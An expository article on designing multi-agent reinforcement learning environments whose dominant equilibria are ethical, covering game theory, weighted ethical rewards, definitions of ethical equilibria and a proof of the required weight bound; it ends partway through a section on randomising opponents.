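# Designing multi-agent environments whose equilibria are ethical

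## Background: learning agents, equilibria and rewards a designer can set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. When several agents learn in one environment, each for its own reward, they can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off, or that people would judge wrong. Ethical environment design is one way to prevent this. The designer adds a second reward, which penalises forbidden acts and encourages praiseworthy ones, and multiplies it by a number large enough that each agent earns the most by behaving ethically. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, worked out the method for several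 agents and tested it on a game in which agents of unequal ability gather apples and can share them through a donation box.

The method rests on a few ideas from game theory, and the prisoner's dilemma is enough to introduce most of them.

### Markov games, policies and returns

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. In the usual story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) retells, the players are two arrested robbers and defecting means confessing. Any payoffs in the right order will do. The ones below, which New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also uses, are what one player earns:

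| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs $T = 5$ (temptation), $R = 3$ (reward), $P = 1$ (punishment) and $S = 0$ (the sucker's payoff).

A Markov game extends this to situations that continue after the first choice. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. It also has a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and every agent's action. The prisoner's dilemma played round after round is a Markov game with a single state, because nothing in the surroundings changes. In an apple-gathering game, the state would include where the agents stand and which apples are left. A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

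An agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each state, the probability of taking each action. The joint policy is the collection of all the agents' policies. To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score is the return, the expected sum of an agent's rewards with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r^i_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

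Here $r^i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $s$ is the starting state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. The papers on ethical environments call this return the value function. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounts $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ add up to 10, so two players who always cooperate get a return of 30 each, and two who always defect get 10 each. If one always defects while the other always cooperates, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 0.

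### Best responses, equilibria and dominance

When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A policy that earns the highest return in that problem is a best response. Against a player who always cooperates, defecting yields 50 and cooperating yields 30. Against one who always defects, defecting yields 10 and cooperating yields 0, so always defecting is the best response to both players.

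A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would earn three times as much if both cooperated.

Defection also has a stronger property. A policy $\pi^i$ is dominant if it is a best response whatever the others do, that is, if

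$$V^i_{\langle \pi^i,\, \rho^{-i}\rangle}(s) \;\ge\; V^i_{\langle \rho^i,\, \rho^{-i}\rangle}(s)$$

for every alternative policy $\rho^i$, every combination $\rho^{-i}$ of the others' policies, and every state $s$ in which the two policies differ. It is strictly dominant if the inequality is strict. When each agent has a dominant policy, those policies together form a dominant equilibrium.

Many equilibria are not dominant. In Stag Hunt, one of the games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a player's reward is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and neither action is dominant. An agent in Stag Hunt has to predict what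 the other will do, whereas an agent with a dominant policy does not. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore aim for dominant equilibria, which each agent can reach by learning independently.

Dominance depends on what policies the model allows, though. If the players can remember past rounds, one of them can follow GRIM, a rule that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, always defecting against GRIM returns 14 (5, then a stream of 1s), while always cooperating returns 30. Always defecting is therefore not a best response to GRIM, so it is no longer dominant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash noted that GRIM is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed last round. With the payoffs here, this requires $\gamma$ to be at least 0.5. A policy in the one-state game cannot follow GRIM because it depends only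 on the current state, but it could if the state also recorded whether anyone had defected.

### Social dilemmas, in one round and in many

A game is a social dilemma when cooperation is good for everyone and something still pulls each player away from it. Leibo and colleagues put this as four conditions on the payoffs:

- $R > P$: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating alone.
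- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting and being the one exploited.
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear): there is a reason to defect, either against a cooperator or against a defector.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meets all four conditions, though it meets the third only narrowly (6 against 5). It involves both greed and fear. Stag Hunt also qualifies, but only through fear.

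Cooperation is a single move in the table, but in a game that lasts a thousand steps, "cooperative" has to describe a whole policy. A sequential social dilemma extends the idea to Markov games. The researcher first fixes one set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting. Policies from these sets then play each other from some starting state, and their long-run returns replace $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if the four returns satisfy the conditions above for at least one starting state. Typically, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by defecting although all would do better if all cooperated.

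Leibo and colleagues' example is a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a while, which earns nothing directly but leaves more apples for the shooter. The researchers classed policies that had learned where apples were plentiful, and rarely fired, as cooperators, and policies that had learned where apples were scarce, and fired often, as defectors. The resulting payoffs had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Because aggression comes in degrees, the researcher has to set cut-offs for the two classes, and policies that fall between them count as neither.

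### Two rewards and one number

So far each agent has had one reward. A designer who also cares how the agents treat each other can assign a pair of rewards to each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first reward could be the payoff from the table, and the second could be −1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. An agent that defects while the other cooperates then receives (5, −1), and if both cooperate, each receives (3, 0). These pairs have no natural order, because (5, −1) has the higher first reward but the lower second one.

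The simplest remedy is a weighted sum, $r_0 + w\,r_e$, where $r_0$ is the individual reward, $r_e$ the ethical one and $w$ the ethical weight. With $w = 1$ the lone defector's 5 becomes 4, still more than 3; a larger weight reverses that. Weighted sums are by far the most popular way of merging objectives in Markov decision processes, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), and there is a good technical reason. The weight can move inside the discounted sum:

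$$V_0 + w V_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \,(r_0 + w\, r_e)_{t+k+1}\right]$$

The agent can therefore learn from the merged reward, one step at a time, with any standard algorithm. This doesn't hold for other ways of merging rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) give an example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, where an agent's score is the smaller of its two reward totals and it must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). The first is better if the agent has already collected (3, 3), and the second is better if it has collected (5, 0). The right action depends on past rewards, so ordinary algorithms, which look only at the current state, can miss it.

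Weighted sums also rule out some policies that people may prefer. Roijers and colleagues describe an environment with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Whatever positive weights one chooses, either the first or the second action scores higher than the third. Yet a mine owner who wants to supply customers for two different minerals might choose the third. The policies that are best under some choice of weights make up the convex hull, and no weighted sum can select a policy outside it. Randomising solves the problem in this example, since an even mix of the first two actions averages (1.5, 1.5), which is better than (1, 1) on both objectives. But randomising is not always acceptable, and Roijers and colleagues give the example of choosing a patient's treatment.

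Ethical requirements often call for giving one objective priority over another, whereas a weighted sum trades them off. A lexicographic order expresses this priority by ranking options on the more important objective and using the other only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, recall the well-known result that assigning each option a single number cannot, in general, reproduce such an order.

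The three actions show why, if the second number is the ethical reward and takes priority. An agent that takes the first action two-thirds of the time and the second action otherwise averages (2, 1). An agent that takes the second action once in 2,000 steps and the third action otherwise averages (0.9995, 1.001). Ethical priority ranks the latter agent higher, although it gains only 0.001 in ethical reward and loses about half the individual reward. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the ethical weight $w$ exceeds 1,000, and the required weight grows without limit as the latter agent takes the second action less often. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general theorem that one reward can reproduce a complete ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum.

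A learning agent needs only the best policy, however, not the complete ranking. Under ethical priority, the best policy here is always to take the second action, which returns (0, 3), and any weight above 1 ranks it first. This is why the blind spot does no harm when one objective has full priority. A policy with the highest possible ethical return is the best one when the individual reward has weight zero, so it lies on the convex hull. In a finite environment, the individual reward can then have a positive weight that chooses among the ethical policies but is too small to favour an unethical one. This is equivalent to fixing the individual weight at 1 and making $w$ large.

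The weight needed depends on the environment. If the first action gave a reward of 30 instead of 3, $w$ would have to exceed 10. Shakerinava and colleagues argue for keeping the two rewards separate, but acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### The single-agent result of 2021

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved that a large enough weight on the ethical reward makes a single agent's optimal policies ethical in any finite environment where an ethical policy exists. They divide the ethical reward into a normative part $r_N$, never positive, which penalises breaches of norms, and an evaluative part $r_E$, never negative, which rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible return on both parts at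 once. No such policy exists if, say, the most praiseworthy course involves breaking a norm, and they compare the requirement that one exists to the maxim that ought implies can. With a sufficient finite weight $w$, every optimal policy under $r_0 + w(r_N + r_E)$, where $r_0$ rewards the agent's own goal, also earns the most $r_0$ of any ethical policy. The proof raises $w$ until each unethical policy falls behind an ethical one, which happens at a finite $w$ because a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. In their example, an agent on its way to a goal finds garbage blocking its path. Throwing the garbage at another agent gives individual, normative and evaluative returns of (4.67, −10, 0), complying with the norm but leaving the bin unused gives (2.27, 0, 0), and taking the garbage to the bin gives (0.59, 0, 2.4). The first is optimal for weights up to 0.24, the second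 from 0.24 to 0.7, and the third above 0.7. An agent trained in the resulting environment with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to use the bin.

### Why change the environment

A designer could instead keep the two rewards separate and build the priority into the agents. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a family of algorithms for this. Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), gives three reasons against relying on them. Each agent would need a more complicated learning algorithm. Each would also have to take the ethical reward into account, which it might not do. Finally, the designer would need control over how the agents learn, which the designer lacks when the agents belong to third parties.

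The last reason matters most in a shared environment. An owner who runs a multi-objective algorithm sets its priorities, and can favour the agent's own goal. Mayoral-Macau (2025) argues in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* that alignment should not be left to that choice. If the environment gives one merged reward, the owner has no priorities left to set, and any algorithm that maximises the reward arrives at ethical behaviour. The idea has precedents. Mechanism design, a field of economics, takes people's preferences as given and shapes the incentives around them. In research on social dilemmas, structural solutions change the rules of the game, typically by adding sanctions or rewards.

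The guarantee holds only for agents that maximise the reward the environment gives them, so it does not cover an agent whose owner trains it on a different reward. The method does not change the states or actions, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that someone has already written a correct ethical reward. The 2021 theorem also concerns a single learner, and in the garbage example the other agent followed a fixed routine. When all the agents learn, the best behaviour for one depends on what the others do, and what counts as ethical may also depend on this.

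## What makes joint behaviour ethical in a game

In a game, whether an agent's policy is ethical depends on what the other agents do, because someone who reaches an accident after the ambulance has left cannot help, however willing they are. A definition of ethical behaviour has to account for this and specify how the ethical reward treats agents who differ.

### The ethical game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work with a multi-objective Markov game, in which each agent receives a list of rewards at every step instead of a single number. In an ethical multi-objective Markov game, the list for agent $i$ has two entries:

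$$\left(r^i_0,\;\; r^i_N + r^i_E\right), \qquad r^i_N \le 0, \quad r^i_E \ge 0$$

The first entry is the individual reward, and the second is the ethical reward, which has the same normative and evaluative parts as in the single-agent method. These parts depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so no agent is penalised for what another does in the same step.

The split between norms and praise comes from moral philosophy. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) recount in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* that older ethical theories sorted actions into the obligatory (because good), the prohibited (because bad) and the permitted (because neither). Twentieth-century philosophers, including Urmson and Chisholm, discussed a further class, supererogatory acts such as charity, which are good although nobody has a duty to perform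 them. A list of norms cannot represent these acts, so a moral value needs a scale of praise as well. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the literature in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that most papers, by contrast, do not state their ethical assumptions explicitly.

The 2022 paper also describes how to turn a moral value into rewards. The value consists of a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action, and a function that scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it). The reward $r_N$ subtracts 1 for each norm the agent breaks, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done. The evaluative reward $r_E$ is the action's score if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an act that is blameworthy but permitted incurs no penalty.

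For games, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add two conditions. Equal treatment requires that every agent get the same normative and evaluative rewards for the same actions, which makes the ethical objective social, meaning that all the agents share it. The condition only makes sense if "the same action" includes the agent's circumstances, and the designer decides which circumstances count. In their gathering game, an agent is penalised for taking from the donation box only if it already has enough apples to survive, so in the same state a rich agent is penalised and a poor one is not.

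The no-contradiction condition is that no action earns praise and a penalty at once:

$$r^i_E(s, a^i)\cdot r^i_N(s, a^i) = 0$$

The 2022 recipe can violate this condition. Suppose an agent has a duty to call an ambulance but comforts the victim instead. That one action earns both praise for comforting and a penalty for the missed call. To fit the 2023 definition, the designer would have to drop the praise or the penalty.

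### Ethical policies and equilibria

Let $V^i_0$, $V^i_N$ and $V^i_E$ be agent $i$'s returns on the three rewards. A policy $\pi^i$ is ethical with respect to the others' policies $\pi^{-i}$ if

$$V^i_{N\,\langle \pi^i,\pi^{-i}\rangle} = \max_{\rho^i} V^i_{N\,\langle \rho^i,\pi^{-i}\rangle} \quad\text{and}\quad V^i_{E\,\langle \pi^i,\pi^{-i}\rangle} = \max_{\rho^i} V^i_{E\,\langle \rho^i,\pi^{-i}\rangle}$$

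In words: given what the others do, no other policy would incur smaller penalties and no other policy would earn more praise. Write $\Pi_e(\pi^{-i})$ for the set of such policies. A best-ethical policy is the member of this set that serves the agent's own goal best:

$$V^i_{0\,\langle \pi^i,\pi^{-i}\rangle} = \max_{\rho^i \in \Pi_e(\pi^{-i})} V^i_{0\,\langle \rho^i,\pi^{-i}\rangle}$$

Best-ethical behaviour is defined by a lexicographic order, with the ethical objective first. If an agent can reach its destination by two harmless routes, one of five steps and one of nine, both routes are ethical but only the shorter is best-ethical.

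A joint policy is an ethical equilibrium if every agent's policy is ethical with respect to the others, and a best-ethical equilibrium if every agent's policy is best-ethical. In the prisoner's dilemma with a second reward of −1 for defecting, mutual cooperation is both an ethical and a best-ethical equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the original payoffs, so the ethical reward must be weighted heavily enough to make it one when the two rewards are combined.

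The 2022 single-agent definition required $V_N = 0$, meaning no violations, whereas the definition for games requires only the best achievable $V_N$. If another agent blocks the exit from a forbidden area where each step incurs a penalty of 1, the trapped agent has no ethical policy under the 2022 definition, but it may still be ethical under the later one if it leaves as soon as it can.

### When no policy is ethical

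Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they keep two parts to stop agents from neglecting some norms while collecting as much praise as possible. For example, suppose someone needs a medicine, and the only supply is in a closed pharmacy. At the first step, an agent can break in, for a normative reward of −1, or wait. If it has the medicine, it can hand it over at the second step for an evaluative reward of 2, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 1.8.

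| Policy | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break in, keep the medicine | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Break in, hand it over | −1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The highest $V_N$ is 0 and the highest $V_E$ is 1.8, and no policy reaches both. Randomising does not help, because breaking in with probability $p$ gives at best $(V_N, V_E) = (-p,\, 1.8p)$. So the game has no ethical policy and no ethical equilibrium. The no-contradiction condition does not rule out this game, because the violation and the good deed are separate actions.

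The sum $V_N + V_E$ still has a maximum, which the agent reaches by breaking in. Had the designer set the praise at 1 instead of 2, the sum for breaking in would be −0.1 and the agent would wait, so the moral choice depends on an arbitrary number. This problem disappears if the pharmacy is open and the agent can buy the medicine. Buying gives $(0, 1.8)$, the maximum on both parts, and is the ethical policy however much it lowers the agent's individual reward. Whenever some policy reaches both maxima, maximising the sum selects only policies that do so, because any policy that falls short on either part has a lower sum. The 2022 paper uses this argument to prove its recipe sound.

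The relative scale of the normative and evaluative parts doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because the definition involves no comparison between them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a designer can multiply each part by its own positive number without changing the set of ethical policies. This holds only when the number multiplies the whole part. If two good deeds compete for an agent's time, changing the praise for just one of them can change which policy is ethical.

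The 2022 paper sets genuine moral dilemmas aside, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That is a fair reply for the pharmacy example, but ethical policies also fail to exist in cases few people would find hard. Suppose an agent can cross an empty road against the lights to help someone who has fallen, or wait for green and help a little later. Waiting follows the norm, but discounting makes the later help worth less, so again no single policy achieves both maxima.

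This definition of an ethical policy is also in tension with the philosophical idea of supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required. An ethical policy must earn the highest possible evaluative return, so it has to perform as many of these acts as it can. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues grant in a footnote that their definition may seem too restrictive, but they defend it as an assumption that their guarantees depend on, like the assumption in game theory that players always maximise their utility.

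### Relative to the rewards and to the other agents

"Ethical" here means ethical according to the reward the designer wrote. In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means staying silent about a robbery. A designer who penalises defecting makes silence the ethical policy. A designer who thinks it wrong to conceal a crime would penalise cooperating instead, and mutual defection would then be the ethical equilibrium. Both games satisfy every condition above. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that if a malicious designer supplies a wrong ethical reward, the agents will pursue it as if it were right, and they advise that an ethics expert oversee any real use.

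An ethical equilibrium also need not maximise total welfare. In the second version of the game, the players earn 2 between them instead of 6. The same can happen with less contrived rewards. In the gathering game, the two agents finish with 43 apples between them when they learn without ethical rewards, and with 27 in the version with the largest donation box, where another 15 lie unused. Apples are not the same as welfare, though, and the weaker agent always survives in the second case but usually does not in the first.

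Whether an agent's policy is ethical also depends on what the other agents do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the philosophers' example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Two agents are walking past, and a rescue earns an evaluative reward of 1. The nearer agent can reach the child at the first step and the farther one at the second. If the nearer agent dives in, the farther one cannot earn any evaluative reward, so walking on is ethical. If the nearer agent walks past, the farther one could earn 0.9, and only policies that rescue the child are ethical. The policy "dive in if the child is still in the water" is ethical in both cases. The existence theorem in the next section requires every agent to have a policy that is ethical whatever the others do.

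### Four neighbouring notions

Other researchers have proposed similar-sounding solution concepts for games. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, plus a second reward of −1 for defecting, distinguishes most of them.

| Notion | What is optimised | By whom | Outcome in this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-ethical equilibrium | Both ethical returns, then the individual return | Each agent, with the others fixed | Mutual cooperation |
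| Pareto-Nash equilibrium | A list of returns, with no ranking among them | Each agent, with the others fixed | Any outcome |
| Alignment equilibrium, for the value "equality" | A score for how well events fit the value | Each agent, with the others fixed | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| Kantian equilibrium | The return if everyone acted alike | Each agent, as if choosing for all | Mutual cooperation |
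| Welfare optimum | The sum of individual returns | A planner, or agents that share one reward | Mutual cooperation |

At a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve one of its returns without worsening another by changing only its own policy. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, prove that every finite multi-objective Markov game has one. In the dilemma, every joint behaviour is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. An agent chooses between $(3, 0)$ and $(5, -1)$ against a cooperator, and between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ against a defector. Defecting always raises the first reward and lowers the second, so neither action is better on both.

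Lin and colleagues also prove that joint behaviour is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the game produced by some choice of strictly positive weights for each agent. When the other agents' behaviour is fixed, the returns an agent can reach form a polytope (a solid with flat faces), and every point on it that no other point beats is the best one for some positive weights. In the dilemma, with the individual weight at 1, defecting is dominant if the ethical weight is below 1, and cooperating is dominant if it is above 2.

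Every best-ethical equilibrium is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Each agent's ethical return is already at its maximum, so a deviation could only help by raising the agent's individual return without lowering its ethical return, which a best-ethical policy rules out. By a theorem of Lin and colleagues, some positive weights therefore make the best-ethical equilibrium a Nash equilibrium, at least in the fixed-length games they study. Making it a dominant equilibrium requires further conditions.

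The alignment equilibrium comes from research on norms and values. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, score each change in the world between −1 and 1 by how desirable it is according to a value, and average the scores over many simulated histories. At an alignment equilibrium, no agent can raise its own average by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Individual goals enter only if "personal gain" is chosen as the value. Norms in this approach remove actions from the game, whereas a normative reward leaves an action available but penalises it.

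Montes and Sierra tested the idea on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 9, 6, 3 and 0. When both players followed "equality" and each cooperated with a fixed probability, every pair of equal probabilities was an equilibrium. This included the pair in which neither player ever cooperates, because both still receive the same payoff. When one player followed "personal gain" and the other "equality", the only equilibrium was mutual defection. Montes and Sierra leave open when an alignment equilibrium exists.

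A Kantian equilibrium, an idea of the economist Roemer, is the action each player would like everyone to take. In a symmetric game, where all players face the same situation, an action $a^*$ qualifies if

$$r(a^*, \dots, a^*) \ge r(a, \dots, a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both cooperate in a Kantian equilibrium. Neither player checks whether deviating alone would benefit them, so a Kantian equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

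*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns this into a learning algorithm. Each agent estimates the value, in every state, of all agents taking the same action, for each possible action. After each step it also learns whether everyone chose the same action, and it updates its estimates only if they did. Each update is then a sample from a single-agent problem in which choosing an action means that everyone chooses it, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. In the repeated version of this dilemma, the agents learned to always cooperate, while ordinary independent Q-learners learned to always defect.

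Kant-Q needs no ethical reward, but its agents must be interchangeable, which rules out the gathering game with its unequal gatherers. They must also all run the algorithm. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that a Kant-Q agent does not detect or punish a defector. An ethical environment requires neither interchangeable agents nor a shared algorithm.

A welfare optimum maximises the sum of individual returns over all joint policies, regardless of how the agents share the total or whether any of them would want to deviate. In the dilemma it happens to agree with the Kantian and ethical solutions. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the best total becomes 7, with one player defecting and the other getting nothing. The other two solutions remain at mutual cooperation, for a total of 6. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw the difference in a simulated fishery with five agents. Learners trained on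 the average catch took a mean of 113 tons per agent over a year, close to the 120 that Kant-Q reached, but they divided it unevenly, whereas Kant-Q gave every agent the same catch.

### Duties that rewards may fail to express

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz objected in 2017 that agents learning values by watching people cannot infer from behaviour alone that there are norms they must follow. They proposed that agents maximise a reward while also obeying norms written in logic. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reply that norms can go straight into the reward, as its normative part. This answers the original objection, since the norms no longer have to be inferred, but it does not fully answer a later objection that a sum of penalties captures some duties badly or not at all.

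One such duty is the contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when an agent has broken another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests graded penalties for such cases. The designer could set 0 for a full cabinet, −1 for a cabinet that is not full with an order placed, and −2 for one with no order. An agent that cannot fill the cabinet then does best to place an order. This policy is ethical under the definition for games, which requires only the best normative return available, but it would not be under the 2022 definition. The norms in the 2022 recipe have no such conditions, so the designer would have to set the grades by hand.

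Duties that depend on the past are harder to capture with rewards. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) cites proofs that, for some requirements about whole sequences of events, no reward based only on the current state can guarantee that the best policy meets them. For example, if an agent promised to return a tool, such a reward cannot penalise it for breaking the promise unless the state records that promise. Adding a memory of past events to the state solves many such cases, but ethical environment design leaves the states unchanged, so they must already include that memory.

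A reward also does not include the reasons behind it. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions, even when the norms conflict, whereas an agent with only a learned reward cannot represent the conflict. Separating the normative and evaluative parts of the reward preserves some of this information for the designer, but the agent still receives a single number.

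Neufeld et al. (2026) train neural-network agents by punishing norm violations. They call the lexicographic ranking of norms in earlier work, which gives some norms strict priority over others, a precarious choice in more complex environments. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead give a single ethical objective priority over the individual one.

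## Why a large enough ethical weight makes ethical behaviour dominant

### The embedding problem

In the single-reward game each agent receives $r_0 + w(r_N + r_E)$, and the designer's only remaining choice is $w$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the multi-agent ethical embedding problem as finding a positive $w$ for which at least one dominant equilibrium of the single-reward game is a best-ethical equilibrium of the original game. They use the same weight for every agent because they think it unfair to give some agents stronger incentives than others, but say that separate weights would lead to the same results.

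Not every game has such a weight. Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which one exists, and the condition needs two definitions. A policy is ethically dominant if, whatever the other agents do, no alternative gives a higher normative return or a higher evaluative return. It is best-ethically-dominant if, in addition, no alternative that is ethical given the others' behaviour gives a higher individual return. The theorem has two premises:

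- The game is finite, with finitely many agents, states and actions.
- Every agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy.

It concludes that for some positive $w$ these policies form a dominant equilibrium of the single-reward game.

The second premise makes the strong assumption that ethical behaviour would already be dominant if the agents cared only about ethics. The theorem extends this to agents who also have goals of their own. The policy can still respond to what others do, provided the state includes that information. In the drowning-child example, the policy could be "dive in if the child is still in the water".

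### The bound behind the proof

Suppose agent $i$ has a best-ethically-dominant policy $\pi^i$ and considers switching to $\rho^i$ while the others follow $\rho^{-i}$. Write $V_e = V_N + V_E$ for the ethical return. From a given state $s$, the switch brings an individual gain $G$ and an ethical loss $L$:

$$G = V^i_{0\,\langle \rho^i,\rho^{-i}\rangle}(s) - V^i_{0\,\langle \pi^i,\rho^{-i}\rangle}(s), \qquad L = V^i_{e\,\langle \pi^i,\rho^{-i}\rangle}(s) - V^i_{e\,\langle \rho^i,\rho^{-i}\rangle}(s)$$

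In the single-reward game, the switch fails to pay when $wL \ge G$. Ethical dominance ensures that $L$ is never negative. If $L = 0$, the new policy is as ethical as the old one, so the second half of the definition ensures $G \le 0$ and the switch doesn't pay at any weight. If $L > 0$, it stops paying once $w$ reaches $G/L$. The policy $\pi^i$ is therefore dominant when

$$w \;\ge\; \max_{\rho^i,\,\rho^{-i},\,s \,:\, L > 0} \frac{G}{L}$$

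As in the single-agent proof, we compare only finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest ratio is finite. Any weight above it makes every less ethical alternative strictly worse, so the largest weight that any one agent needs works for all of them.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reach the theorem through two propositions. Proposition 1 is that at some weight every dominant policy of the single-reward game is ethically dominant, and Proposition 2 strengthens this to best-ethically-dominant. Both would hold trivially if the single-reward game had no dominant policy. The theorem needs the converse, that a best-ethically-dominant policy becomes dominant. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, a 2022 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, argues for the converse in one sentence. The 2023 proof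 uses the converse without that argument, and the ratio bound supplies the missing step.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each agent also gets an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 in payoff and loses 1 in ethical reward, a ratio of 2. Defecting against a defector gains 1 and loses 1, a ratio of 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant when the weight on the ethical reward is greater than 2, the larger ratio.

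| Ethical weight | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 1 and 2 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Above 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

In the middle range, the ethical reward is strong enough to make an agent cooperate with a defector but too weak to stop it exploiting a cooperator. One player then earns an individual payoff of 5 and the other 0. There is also an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability $w - 1$, so at a weight of 1.5 both defect at the same time in a quarter of games. A designer who sets the weight a little too low can therefore get an unequal outcome that would not occur in either the original game or the ethical one.

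Deterring a mild lapse can take a larger ethical weight than deterring a serious one, because the agent gives up little ethical return by committing the mild one. In the garbage example from 2021, leaving the bin unused has a ratio of 0.7, while throwing the garbage at the other agent instead of using the bin has a ratio of 0.33.

The ratio compares returns, so a single violation with lasting benefits can also need a large weight. Suppose breaking a norm once incurs a penalty of 1 and then brings the agent an extra reward of 1 at every later step. The discounted gain is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

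The maximum also covers every policy the others could follow, so an odd policy can raise the weight needed for dominance. Consider the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the state record what each player did in the first round. An opponent could cooperate in the first round and afterwards cooperate only if the other player defected in that round. Against this opponent, always cooperating gives an individual return of 3, while defecting once and then cooperating gives 32, at an ethical loss of 1. The weight needed to make cooperation dominant therefore rises from 2 to 29, although 2 is still enough to make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues need an extra condition to exclude such gaps when they compute a weight.

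### Opponents who randomise

The proof considers only deterministic policies, "without loss of generality". It cites the indifference principle, under which an agent that randomises in a best response must be indifferent between the actions it mixes, so it could do as well by always choosing one of them. This justifies the restriction for the agent's own policy, because a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

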